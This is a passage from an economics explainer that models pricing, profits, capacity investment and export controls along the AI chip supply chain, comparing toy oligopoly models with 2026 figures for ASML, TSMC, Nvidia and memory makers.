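Moving first does not help the producers much. They earn less than they would under full competition, when owners of cheap gas fields still make money, and the traders earn almost twice as much as the producers. The number of firms at each stage explains this. If all firms have constant and equal costs, the combined profit of *I* producers is (*R* + 1)/*I* times that of *R* traders. One foundry selling directly to three clouds would earn four times their combined profit, but thirteen producers facing one trader would together earn less than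 a sixth of the trader's. The producers in GASTALE do better than that because their costs rise with output. Upstream firms therefore benefit from their position only if their stage is concentrated too.

Actual prices in 1995 only partly support the model. In most countries they were closest to the version in which traders add no margin, even though nearly every country had a national monopoly. Many of these monopolies were state-owned, which may be why they did not charge what a private monopolist would. German prices matched the version with two margins, and industry and power stations there paid even more than it predicts. Boots and colleagues point to cross-ownership and agreements that gave German companies exclusive territories.

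They conclude that governments should not discourage vertical integration where they cannot prevent an oligopoly of traders. To simulate integration, they let every producer run its own trading arm in every country. Consumer surplus rises from $11.7 billion to $28.9 billion, but the companies' total profit falls from $28.7 billion to $20.1 billion, so gas companies had little reason to integrate in the way that would have helped their customers most. Integration raises profit in the chip example because it leaves a single monopolist, whereas in GASTALE it replaces a national monopolist with thirteen competitors.

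### Do the upstream firms earn the most?

In the chip example, the foundry earns twice as much as the designer and eight times as much as the clouds. Margins as a share of price also shrink at each stage down the chain, from 67 percent at the foundry to 25 percent at the designer and 6 percent at the clouds. These percentages depend on the invented cost of 20, but their order does not. A machine maker such as ASML, at the top of the chain, should do best.

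The gross margins in the companies' accounts for the third quarter of 2026 are in the opposite order. Gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, is the closest published figure to the margin in the model.

| Stage | Company | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 57.5% | €5.0 billion |
| Foundry | TSMC | 66.4% | about $24 billion |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | 74.8% | $65.3 billion |

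The ASML figures come from Nordqvist (2026), *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, and the TSMC figures from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, a Taiwanese news report. Nvidia published its own figures, for a quarter that ended on 25 October.

These totals include products that have nothing to do with AI, such as the iPhone processors TSMC makes for Apple. Nvidia's accounts allow a cleaner test. Its revenue of $115.8 billion and its gross margin imply that the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $87 billion. The $29 billion covers the foundry, the packaging, the memory and everything else. Even if Nvidia's suppliers had no costs and the whole sum was profit, they would have earned about a third as much as Nvidia, whereas in the model the foundry alone earns twice as much as Nvidia.

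HBM makers' margins are harder to determine. Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won on sales of 195 trillion, a margin of 55 percent (권, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*). But those figures include phones, televisions and ordinary memory, and Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's HBM sales, $8.7 billion, is only about 6 percent of the company's sales. The large clouds' accounts also mix AI with other business, so we cannot use them to test the thin cloud margin in the model.

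Over the past year the gap in gross margin between the foundry, TSMC, and the designer, Nvidia, has narrowed, which is the direction we would expect from the model. TSMC's margin rose by 6.9 percentage points and Nvidia's by 1.4. Nvidia also expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. Nvidia's profit still grew faster than TSMC's because its sales doubled. Margins also move for reasons unrelated to market power. TSMC's fell from one quarter to the next because it shipped more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Any stage that runs out of capacity can also charge more until it has built more capacity.

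### Why the foundry does not take more

The traders in GASTALE, like the designer and the clouds in the example, accept whatever price the stage above them sets. Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers and need not simply accept TSMC's price. Boots and colleagues admitted that their assumption might fail for very large buyers. They left buyer power out because economists had no agreed way to model a market in which both buyers and sellers have market power.

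In *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (Bizzarri, 2025), each firm submits a schedule of how much it will buy and sell at every price, and the market settles where the schedules cross. Each firm knows that its schedule affects both the price it pays and the price it charges. The schedules stand in for negotiations whose details an outsider cannot see.

He then compares this with the usual assumption that firms take input prices as given, and finds that this assumption overstates the profit that goes upstream and understates the final price. In a chain with the same number of identical firms at every stage, and at least two at each, profits rise with each step upstream if firms take input prices as given, but every firm earns the same if they use their buying power. When the number of firms differs between stages, the stage with fewer firms earns more, wherever it is in the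 chain.

A strong buyer can raise the final price, because it pushes down the price of an input by buying less of it and then has less to sell. In Bizzarri's smallest example, a producer with no costs sells both to consumers and to one processing firm. The processor's buying power raises the final price from 0.75 to about 0.79 and leaves the input price at 0.50. Profits calculated from his figures are slightly lower for both firms, and the split between them hardly changes. The shift of profit downstream therefore depends on the shape of the chain, and it is much clearer in the chain with equal stages.

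Adding buyer power to the model brings it closer to the actual profits of TSMC and Nvidia, but a mismatch remains. The model no longer implies that TSMC should earn more simply because it is upstream. However, it suggests that equally concentrated stages should earn about the same, and Nvidia keeps at least three times as much as its suppliers do on the same goods. Advanced chipmaking is about as concentrated as accelerator design, so the number of firms cannot explain the difference. Customers' existing software, written for Nvidia's chips, may explain part of it.

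The form of the contracts also matters. In the example, the foundry names a price and the designer decides how much to buy. Nvidia instead commits to purchases from its suppliers far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and the new total was more than 13 times the cost of the goods it sold that quarter. European gas companies had similar take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer paid for an agreed amount whether or not it took delivery.

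A contract that fixes the quantity can remove the margin between the two firms. The foundry and the designer maximise their joint profit by selling 30 units to the clouds. They then earn 1,200 together, compared with 900 when each sets its own price, and users pay 70 instead of 85. How the two share the 1,200 depends on what each could do without the other. In bargaining models, the modeller usually picks a number that determines the split, which is Bizzarri's objection to them. If the designer got three-quarters, the foundry would earn 300, half of what it could earn by naming its price and letting the designer choose the quantity.

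A foundry might accept such a split if it expects to deal with the same customers for decades, because a very high price today could persuade them to pay for a rival's factory. ASML also seems to charge less than it could. Nordqvist reports that ASML's planned output will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. A seller maximising this year's profit would raise its price until demand fell to match its output, but ASML has the lowest gross margin of the three and is looking into building more capacity. This evidence is indirect because the prices of individual machines are private.

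### Why clouds design their own chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design accelerators, and an obvious reason is to avoid paying another designer's margin. According to the filing summarised by secwatch.observer, Nvidia's sales to the biggest data-centre operators were $60.1 billion for the quarter. If Nvidia earned its average gross margin on those sales, about $45 billion of that was gross profit. A cloud company that designs its own chip can keep some of this money if the chip is good enough and customers can move their software to it.

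In the example with a foundry, suppose one of the three clouds starts designing its own chips and buys them from the foundry at 60 instead of paying the designer 80. The designer cuts its price to 70 to keep the other two as customers. The final column shows what happens if those two also design their own chips. The profits don't subtract the cost of designing a chip.

| | No cloud has its own chip | One cloud does | All three do |
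|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Final price | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| Foundry's profit | 600 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Designer's profit | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Profit of the first cloud to switch | 25 | 225 | 100 |
| Profit of each other cloud | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The first cloud gains 200, so it will switch if a design costs less than that. A design costs about the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so only the largest clouds find it worthwhile. The gain shrinks once competitors switch too. The clouds that still buy from the designer save 10 on each chip, but the final price also falls by 10, so their customers get the benefit. A cloud that credibly threatens to design a chip might get part of this discount without paying for a design.

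A merger between a designer and a cloud would also remove a margin, but the merged firm might refuse to supply other clouds. Bizzarri examines such a merger, in which a monopoly supplier buys one of its customers and cuts off the rest. Removing the margin helps users, but reduced competition harms them. For some intermediate numbers of customers, the merger makes society better off if the model gives firms buying power, but worse off in the standard model of a chain of Cournot sellers. A competition authority could therefore approve or block the same deal depending on which model it used.

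Custom chips do not reduce the foundry's market power. Its best price is 60 in every column of the table, and its profit doubles as the designer's falls to zero, because the clouds order more chips when they are cheaper. TSMC fabricates most custom accelerators as well as Nvidia's, and both need the same packaging and HBM. If TSMC's factories are already full, it cannot make the extra 10 or 15 units, and a cloud's own chips displace someone else's. Whether or not the factories are full, the HHI for accelerators would fall, while the indices for fabrication and packaging would not change.

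## Modelling capacity, shortages and investment

In the examples so far, every seller could make as many units as it liked at a cost of 20 each. Real chipmakers choose their capacity years before they know how much customers will buy, and until a new factory opens they can sell only what the old ones make. The running example therefore splits the cost of 20 into 15 for the capacity to make one unit, which a firm pays whether or not it uses that capacity, and 5 to make the unit.

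### Build first, then compete on price

Sellers with ample capacity who compete on price drive the price down to 20, while Cournot sellers keep it at 40. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) showed that limited capacity can make price competition produce the Cournot outcome. In the model, two firms build capacity at the same time, see each other's capacity, and then set prices. When capacity is costly, the Cournot outcome is the only equilibrium outcome.

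The same reasoning works for three firms with 20 units of capacity each. At a price of 40 they sell everything. A firm that charges 39 gains nothing, because it has no more units to sell. A firm that charges 41 sells only to the 19 customers the others cannot serve, and its earnings after operating costs fall from 700 to 684. A firm that built a 21st unit would have to accept a price of 39 to sell them all, and its profit after paying for capacity would fall from 400 to 399.

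Kreps and Scheinkman's proof requires capacity to have a positive marginal cost, though this can be small compared with the cost of operation. It also needs a rule for who gets served when the cheapest seller runs out. They chose the rule that is best for consumers as a group, under which the buyers willing to pay the most get the cheapest units, and warned that this choice was "not innocuous". Davidson and Deneckere re-examined the model in 1986 and, according to a summary in a bachelor's thesis by Roerade, found that the outcome tends to be more competitive than Cournot, with firms of unequal size. However, *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* finds that when products differ, as accelerators do, any equilibrium of the two-step game is also a Cournot equilibrium under fairly general conditions.

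Capacity also has to be a hard limit. If firms can exceed it at a small extra cost, the price is between 20 and 40. Management said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. This adds 3-nanometre capacity but reduces capacity for 5-nanometre chips, which many accelerators still use.

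### Building early to keep rivals out

Capacity can also discourage newcomers. In a 1980 model by the economist Avinash Dixit, an established firm builds before a newcomer decides whether to enter. Once the firm has paid for its factory, it chooses how much to produce as if each unit cost 5, while the newcomer, which has yet to build, faces a cost of 20 per unit.

With the basic demand curve, *P* = 100 − *Q*, two firms that build at the same time sell about 27 units each and earn 711 each. Against a firm that has already built 40 units, a newcomer would sell only about 22 and earn 469. If the newcomer also had to spend 500 developing a manufacturing process, it would enter only if the other firm had not yet built. With the newcomer out, the established firm would sell its 40 units at the monopoly price of 60. A firm that fears entry therefore has a reason to build early.

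*Modelling an electricity market oligopoly with a competitive fringe and generation investments* (Devine and Siddiqui, 2020) studies a similar motive in a market based on Ireland's power system in 2025. Two large firms can influence the price, two small ones take it as given, and all four can build power plants. A mixed complementarity problem works poorly here because it has each large firm take the small firms' output as fixed, like the oil cartel in the Cournot version. Devine and Siddiqui instead put the small firms' best responses inside each large firm's profit problem, then searched for an outcome in which no large firm could gain by changing its decisions alone. Modellers call this an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints.

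In the model, the large firms sometimes sell electricity below marginal cost, because low prices discourage the small firms from building new plants. The model has several equilibria, which differ in investment and in the firms' profits, but prices and consumers' costs are much the same in all of them. If this held for chips, such a model would predict prices better than it would predict which company builds the next factory.

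### When demand jumps

Suppose the three firms have built 60 units of capacity and demand then rises to *P* = 160 − *Q*. They can't make more than 60 units, so the price goes to 100. With unlimited capacity and an operating cost of 5 per unit, the three Cournot sellers would have sold about 116 units at a price of about 44. The difference of about 56 is scarcity rent, the part of the price above cost that exists because capacity is full.

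A firm that adds one unit lowers the price to 99 and raises its own profit by 59, so all three build. They stop at 35 units each, where the price is 55. Each firm then earns 1,225, which is less than it earned during the shortage, but a firm that stayed at 20 units while its rivals expanded to 35 each would earn only 1,000.

The result changes if the firms have to build before they know whether the new demand will last. Suppose there is an even chance that demand falls back to *P* = 100 − *Q*. The last unit of capacity would stand idle if demand fell, so to cover its cost of 15 it has to earn 30 over operating cost if demand stays high. The firms build 31.25 units each, or 93.75 in total.

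| | Capacity | Units sold | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old demand | 60 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| Demand jumps, no new plants yet | 60 | 60 | 100 | 1,600 |
| New plants, demand certain to last | 105 | 105 | 55 | 1,225 |
| New plants, even chance of a fall: demand lasts | 93.75 | 93.75 | 66.25 | 1,445 |
| New plants, even chance of a fall: demand falls | 93.75 | 71.25 | 28.75 | 95 |

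A 50 percent chance of a slump reduces capacity by only 11 percent, because the profits from a shortage are so large compared with the cost of a plant. Total capacity falls to about 71 only when the chance that demand lasts is as low as one in four.

The last row assumes that the firms keep limiting their sales in the slump, as Cournot sellers would. If they undercut each other instead, each would lose about 205, and a firm expecting this price war would want to build fewer than 31.25 units. Kreps and Scheinkman noted that many of their colleagues expected uncertain demand to change their result dramatically.

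### Wafers, memory and packaging

The chain can make only as many accelerators as the scarcest of wafers, HBM and packaging allows:

*Q* = min(*K* wafers, *K* memory, *K* packaging)

where each *K* is the number of accelerators that the stage could supply. If there are enough wafers for 70 accelerators, enough memory for 60 and enough packaging for 65, the chain makes 60. Ten more wafers would add nothing. Five more units of memory would raise output to 65, and any further memory would be useless until packaging expanded too.

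In early 2026, 3-nanometre wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging were all in short supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined each of them in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) to find out whether making chips for China would leave fewer for American buyers. According to the paper, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, and some customers reportedly offered double the usual price. The three HBM makers had sold all their output for 2026, and Micron could meet only 50 to 66 percent of its customers' demand for memory. TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging capacity it had requested.

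Wafers and packaging stayed in short supply for the rest of the year. In June, TSMC's Wei told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, TSMC was short of its newest processes and CoWoS packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). On the same call, TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Advanced capacity was still short on 23 November, even after a fall in AI shares (DIGITIMES, 2026, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求*).

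Most of this evidence comes from sellers, who benefit when customers and investors believe that supply is scarce. The offers of double the price are better evidence because they come from buyers. It is harder to say which input is the bottleneck at any moment. TSMC told investors in January that its wafers were the main limit on AI, ahead of electricity (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*), but the company does not make HBM and cannot see the whole chain.

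### Who collects the scarcity rent

The owner of a stage at full capacity may not collect the rent, because it sells to a designer, who sets the price of the finished accelerator. Suppose designers buy the 60 chips, the chip price is their only cost, and chipmakers run their plants at full capacity. Users pay 100 per chip in any case. After the operating cost of 5 per chip, designers and chipmakers have 95 × 60 = 5,700 to divide.

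The designers buy chips the way GASTALE's traders buy gas, which determines the highest chip price at which they will take all 60 units.

| Designers | Highest chip price | Chipmakers' share | Designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 2,100 | 3,600 |
| Three | 80 | 4,500 | 1,200 |
| Many | 100 | 5,700 | 0 |

A single designer keeps most of the money although it owns none of the scarce manufacturing capacity. If the chipmakers charged more than 40, it would order fewer chips, and some of their capacity would stand idle. With Nvidia's share of accelerators at about 86 percent, the market is probably closer to the first row than to the last. This may help explain why Nvidia has a higher gross margin than TSMC, which the number of firms at each stage could not explain.

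Reserving capacity strengthens the designer's position. IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. Rivals need packaging to undercut Nvidia, so the booking protects Nvidia's price as well as its supply. TSMC denies favouring some customers over others, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Amazon obtained more 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 as it expanded its own chip designs, though Chen's September report still described Nvidia and Apple as dominating TSMC's advanced capacity.

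A supplier can also collect rent when another supplier's input is the bottleneck. Suppose HBM limits output to 60 accelerators, while a monopoly foundry could make processors for 70. Three designers would pay up to 80 for a processor and its memory together. The foundry can raise its price without losing a sale until the two prices add up to 80, so it competes with the memory makers for the same money. Conversely, when one complement becomes easier to buy, demand for the others rises. TSMC, for example, expects its wafer business to benefit if rivals add packaging capacity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

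TSMC's prices suggest that it charges much less than it could. Customers offered to pay double, yet its average wafer price in the second quarter of 2026 was below analysts' expectations, according to S&P Global. TSMC attributed that quarter's higher gross margin mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. Its pricing may be changing. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes the company as more open about its bargaining power in October, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also suggests a change. Smaller suppliers have been quicker to raise prices. Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reported in July that independent packaging companies and foundries making older kinds of chip were doing so.

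Like the large Irish power firms, TSMC may be keeping prices low to discourage rivals. Tesla and SpaceX have already started a rival chipmaking project called TeraFab, and Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing cooperation on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

### What the chipmakers are building

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Longport. In July it raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected. In October it raised its sales growth forecast for the year to 44 percent but left the spending plan unchanged, Focus Taiwan reported.

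TSMC is investing far more money than before, but in roughly the same proportion to its revenue. Its quarterly results and fourth-quarter forecast imply 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, so it is investing about 35 percent of revenue, compared with about 33 percent in 2025. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the usual range since 2009 at 30 to 50 percent.

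The new plants will open over several years. TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to *台积电法說会*, 张's Chinese account of the October call. A second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and a newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. In July, TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, but Wei said the timing would depend on the market.

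Packaging can grow faster. TSMC's CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to market talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). That would be at least 40 percent more than the 2026 monthly average, which would be below about 142,000 on IFP's figures. TSMC's outside packaging partners are also expanding, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

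Among the memory makers, Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50 percent, to about 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026. IFP estimated in March that this would add only 10 percent to the whole market, because Samsung then had about a fifth of it. Most of the new capacity was for HBM4, the newest generation, while most of the accelerators IFP examined used the older HBM3e. SK Hynix and Micron were building new factories, but neither expected mass production there before 2027.

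### Withholding, caution or building time

Chipmakers may expand slowly because they are withholding capacity to keep prices high, because they fear another glut, or because factories take years to build. In the example, the three firms together earn 4,800 during the shortage. If a single firm owned all 60 units, it would expand only to 70, and its profit would rise to 4,900. TSMC is much closer to a single seller of advanced wafers than to one of three, so it has less to gain from ending a shortage than the Cournot result of 105 units suggests.

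ICLE argues that a leading chipmaker's high profits at full capacity are returns to scarcity or innovation, because a monopolist would restrict output. Running at full capacity does rule out restricting output from existing factories, but a company can also restrict supply by building less capacity. The single owner in the example runs all 70 of its units at full capacity and withholds supply by not building the other 35, which utilisation figures can't show.

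Total capacity is also not enough to infer the motive. Three competing firms that see only a one in four chance that demand will last together build about 71 units, almost the same as the single owner who is certain that it will.

A chipmaker's response when customers offer to bear the risk can help show whether it is being cautious or withholding capacity. If customers promised to pay the 15 for any capacity left idle in a slump, cautious firms would again build 105 units, while a single owner would still prefer 70. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments partly provide such a guarantee, as does a prepayment that helps fund a factory. If TSMC turned down guarantees covering the whole life of a plant, withholding would be a more likely explanation than caution. Commitments for a few years are a weaker test, because a factory takes longer than that to earn back its cost.

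The time needed to add capacity is easier to check. TSMC says a new process takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production, and 박 reports that chipmaking equipment is still in short supply. These delays explain why wafer supply cannot catch up with demand within a year, but not why TSMC did not order more factories three years ago. They explain less of the packaging shortage. CoWoS equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, but packaging was already short in the third quarter of 2025 and still short a year later. Chen reported in July that equipment makers were waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them, a delay TSMC could have avoided.

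TSMC's account of its planning suggests caution. Before accepting customers' forecasts, it checks their finances, data centre construction and power supply, and it has sent a team to inspect progress in the United States. It still finds that demand exceeds supply. Wei also said that TSMC does not want to leave business to others. An incumbent in Dixit's model would have reason to say the same to deter entry.

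TSMC's pricing is the best evidence against withholding. Holding back capacity is profitable only if the seller then charges what the shortage allows, and TSMC has been charging much less. Withholding is harder to rule out for the memory makers. They have good reason to fear a glut, since the one in 2023 left SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division with heavy losses. But they also have a record of price-fixing, and with three of them competing, each should be keener to expand than a single seller would be. Fear of a glut would no longer be a good explanation for limiting capacity if HBM stays short after the new factories open in 2027 while its makers turn down long-term orders that would pay for more.

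## Adding an export restriction to the model

When factories are full, selling an accelerator abroad may leave one fewer for customers at home. An export control (a government rule that bans, caps, taxes or licenses sales abroad) can then help domestic buyers as well as hurting the seller. When factories have spare capacity, the control still hurts the seller but doesn't affect domestic buyers.

### American chip controls since 2022

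The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes American export rules and decides on licences. In October 2022 it began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A rule of 25 October 2023 refined these controls, according to comments by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

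Three more rules followed in six weeks at the end of the Biden administration. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. On 15 January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system and added controls on the weights (the numbers learned in training) of some AI models. A day later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries and packaging companies responsible for checking what their customers' chips were for. Industry and allied governments objected to the worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system.

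The administration then loosened the controls on one class of chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an accelerator from 2024 that is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had normally refused such licences, but now it considers each application on its merits if the chip is below two performance limits. The exporter must certify that

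- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the units of that chip shipped to customers in the United States;
- the exports will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips;
- the exports will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave. The White House separately proposed a 25 percent charge on the sales.

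The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS (2026) gave its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers, and formally repeals most of the worldwide system of January 2025.

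Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would require exporters to track advanced chips or monitor their inventory abroad. The third would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment by companies in allied countries. Nvidia has meanwhile stopped selling H200s under licence.

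### One seller and two countries

Suppose a single seller supplies a home market with the usual demand, *P* = 100 − *Q*, and a foreign market with demand *P* = 100 − 2*Q*, which is half as large at every price. Each unit costs 20 to make. With no limit on capacity, the seller maximizes profit by selling 40 units at home and 20 abroad, both at a price of 60. Its profit is 1,600 at home and 800 abroad.

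An export ban costs the seller the 800. Home buyers gain nothing, because the seller could already make as many units for them as it wanted to sell. It still sells them 40 units at 60.

Now suppose that the seller can make only 45 units. It divides them so that the last unit brings in the same revenue in each market, since otherwise it would gain by moving a unit from one to the other:

100 − 2*Q*(home) = 100 − 4*Q*(foreign)

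Without a ban, the seller sells 30 units at home and 15 abroad, at a price of 70 in both markets. After a ban, it moves 10 of the 15 export units to home buyers, and the home price falls to 60. It leaves the other 5 units of capacity idle because a 41st unit sold at home would add less revenue than it costs to make. The seller's profit falls from 2,250 to 1,600, while home buyers' surplus rises from 450 to 800. The home country is therefore 300 worse off, leaving aside any gain in security.

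| Capacity | Home sales before a ban | Home price before | Home sales after | Home price after | Share of exports redirected to home buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24 | 76 | 36 | 64 | all |
| 45 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 60 | two thirds |
| 54 | 36 | 64 | 40 | 60 | about a fifth |
| 60 or more | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | none |

Units sit idle in the model because the seller saves the full cost of 20 on each one it doesn't make. A seller that had already spent 15 of that, like the chipmakers that built their factories before demand jumped, would sell all 45 units at home at 55 each. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments put it closer to this case, so a ban during a shortage would probably leave little capacity idle.

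### Caps and revenue shares

In a mixed complementarity problem, a cap on exports works like the capacity of a pipeline, and a ban is a cap of zero. The congestion fee becomes the value to the seller of being allowed to export one more unit. With no capacity limit and an export cap of 10, that value is 40.

A revenue share instead raises the seller's effective cost per exported unit. If the government takes 25 percent of foreign revenue, the seller keeps 75 percent, so it behaves as if each exported unit cost 20 / 0.75 = 26.7. The table compares the policies.

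| Capacity | Policy | Foreign sales | Foreign price | Home price | Seller's profit | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 20 | 60 | 60 | 2,400 | 0 |
| No limit | 25% revenue share | 18.3 | 63.3 | 60 | 2,104 | 290 |
| No limit | Cap of 10 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 2,200 | 0 |
| No limit | Ban | 0 | | 60 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 45 | None | 15 | 70 | 70 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 45 | 25% revenue share | 13 | 74 | 68 | 1,998 | 241 |
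| 45 | Cap of 10 | 10 | 80 | 65 | 2,175 | 0 |
| 45 | Ban | 0 | | 60 | 1,600 | 0 |

Without a capacity limit, the revenue share reduces exports by only 8 percent. It raises 290 for the government, mostly out of the seller's profit, which falls by 296. The seller would prefer a cap that halved its exports, because the higher foreign price would make up for most of the lost sales. A revenue share therefore does very little to keep chips out of a country if the seller has a large margin. It works better on a seller with a thin margin. If each unit cost 60, a 25 percent share would cut exports from 10 to 5.

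A government can also combine the two policies, as the White House proposed for the H200. With a cap of 10 and no capacity limit, adding the 25 percent share raises 200 for the government and leaves exports at 10, because the seller would still want to sell more than the cap allows.

The January 2026 cap limits exports to a proportion of American sales rather than a fixed number. In the example it would have no effect, since the seller already exports half as much as it sells at home. If the foreign market were as large as the home market, the seller would sell 40 units in each without a cap. Under a 50 percent cap, it would sell 48 at home and 24 abroad, because each extra unit sold at home would allow it to export another half unit. The additional home sales would lower the home price to 52.

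That incentive is probably weak for the H200. According to IFP, the cap counts all American shipments since the chip first went on sale, and American customers have mostly moved on to newer models. IFP estimates that the cap would allow between nearly 800,000 and one million H200s. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, so the cap would bind if it were the only obstacle.

### How many American chips an H200 displaces

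IFP also estimated how much computing power American customers would lose if Nvidia made H200s for China. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM3e memory and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so for each H200 made for China, American users lose about 1.7 times the computing power that China gains.

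These are the largest possible losses, as IFP acknowledges. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more HBM3e and that all of the memory would otherwise go into B200s for American customers. This corresponds to a capacity of 36 in the two-country example, where every unit kept from foreign buyers goes to a home buyer. IFP puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly three quarters. If American customers received only that share of the extra B200s, they would gain about 56,000.

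The ratio also depends on which input limits production. If that input were wafers, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, because a B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one. The United States would then lose little more computing power than China gained.

IFP found only weak evidence that exporting chips Nvidia had already made would harm American buyers. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and combined sales of the H200 and the similar H100 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling this stock abroad looks more like the example without a capacity limit. Some American customers might still have wanted the chips at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, since the price of renting an H200 rose during 2025.

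By contrast, there is good evidence that new H200s compete with Nvidia's newest Rubin chips for the same factories. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s in early 2026, then reportedly switched the capacity to Rubin in March while it waited for China to approve the H200 imports.

In the example with 45 units, the seller could honestly certify under the January rule that its exports delay no home orders, because at a price of 70 home buyers want only the 30 units they get. Home buyers would still be better off under a ban, which would give them 40 units at 60. The rule's separate condition on foundry capacity covers this harm, but exporters and BIS would have to know what a foundry would otherwise have made. IFP points out that an exporter cannot see this across all of a foundry's customers, and suggests that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly.

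### The case against strict controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also accepted that American customers should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than customers in any other country.

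The second principle, if the company follows it, addresses much of the concern about diversion. A seller with a queue of American customers could serve them before exporting anything. A ban would then cost it little, because it could sell the same chips to the next customer in the queue at about the same price. Lost sales are therefore a weak argument against controls during a shortage. The argument would be stronger once factories could meet demand, since in the example a ban costs the seller a third of its profit when capacity is unlimited.

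The argument about American technology concerns what foreign customers do after a ban. The example assumes that they have no other supplier and go without, so it leaves out the possibility that a ban helps a Chinese chipmaker grow. Someone who thinks this effect is large could accept every number in the tables and still oppose the ban.

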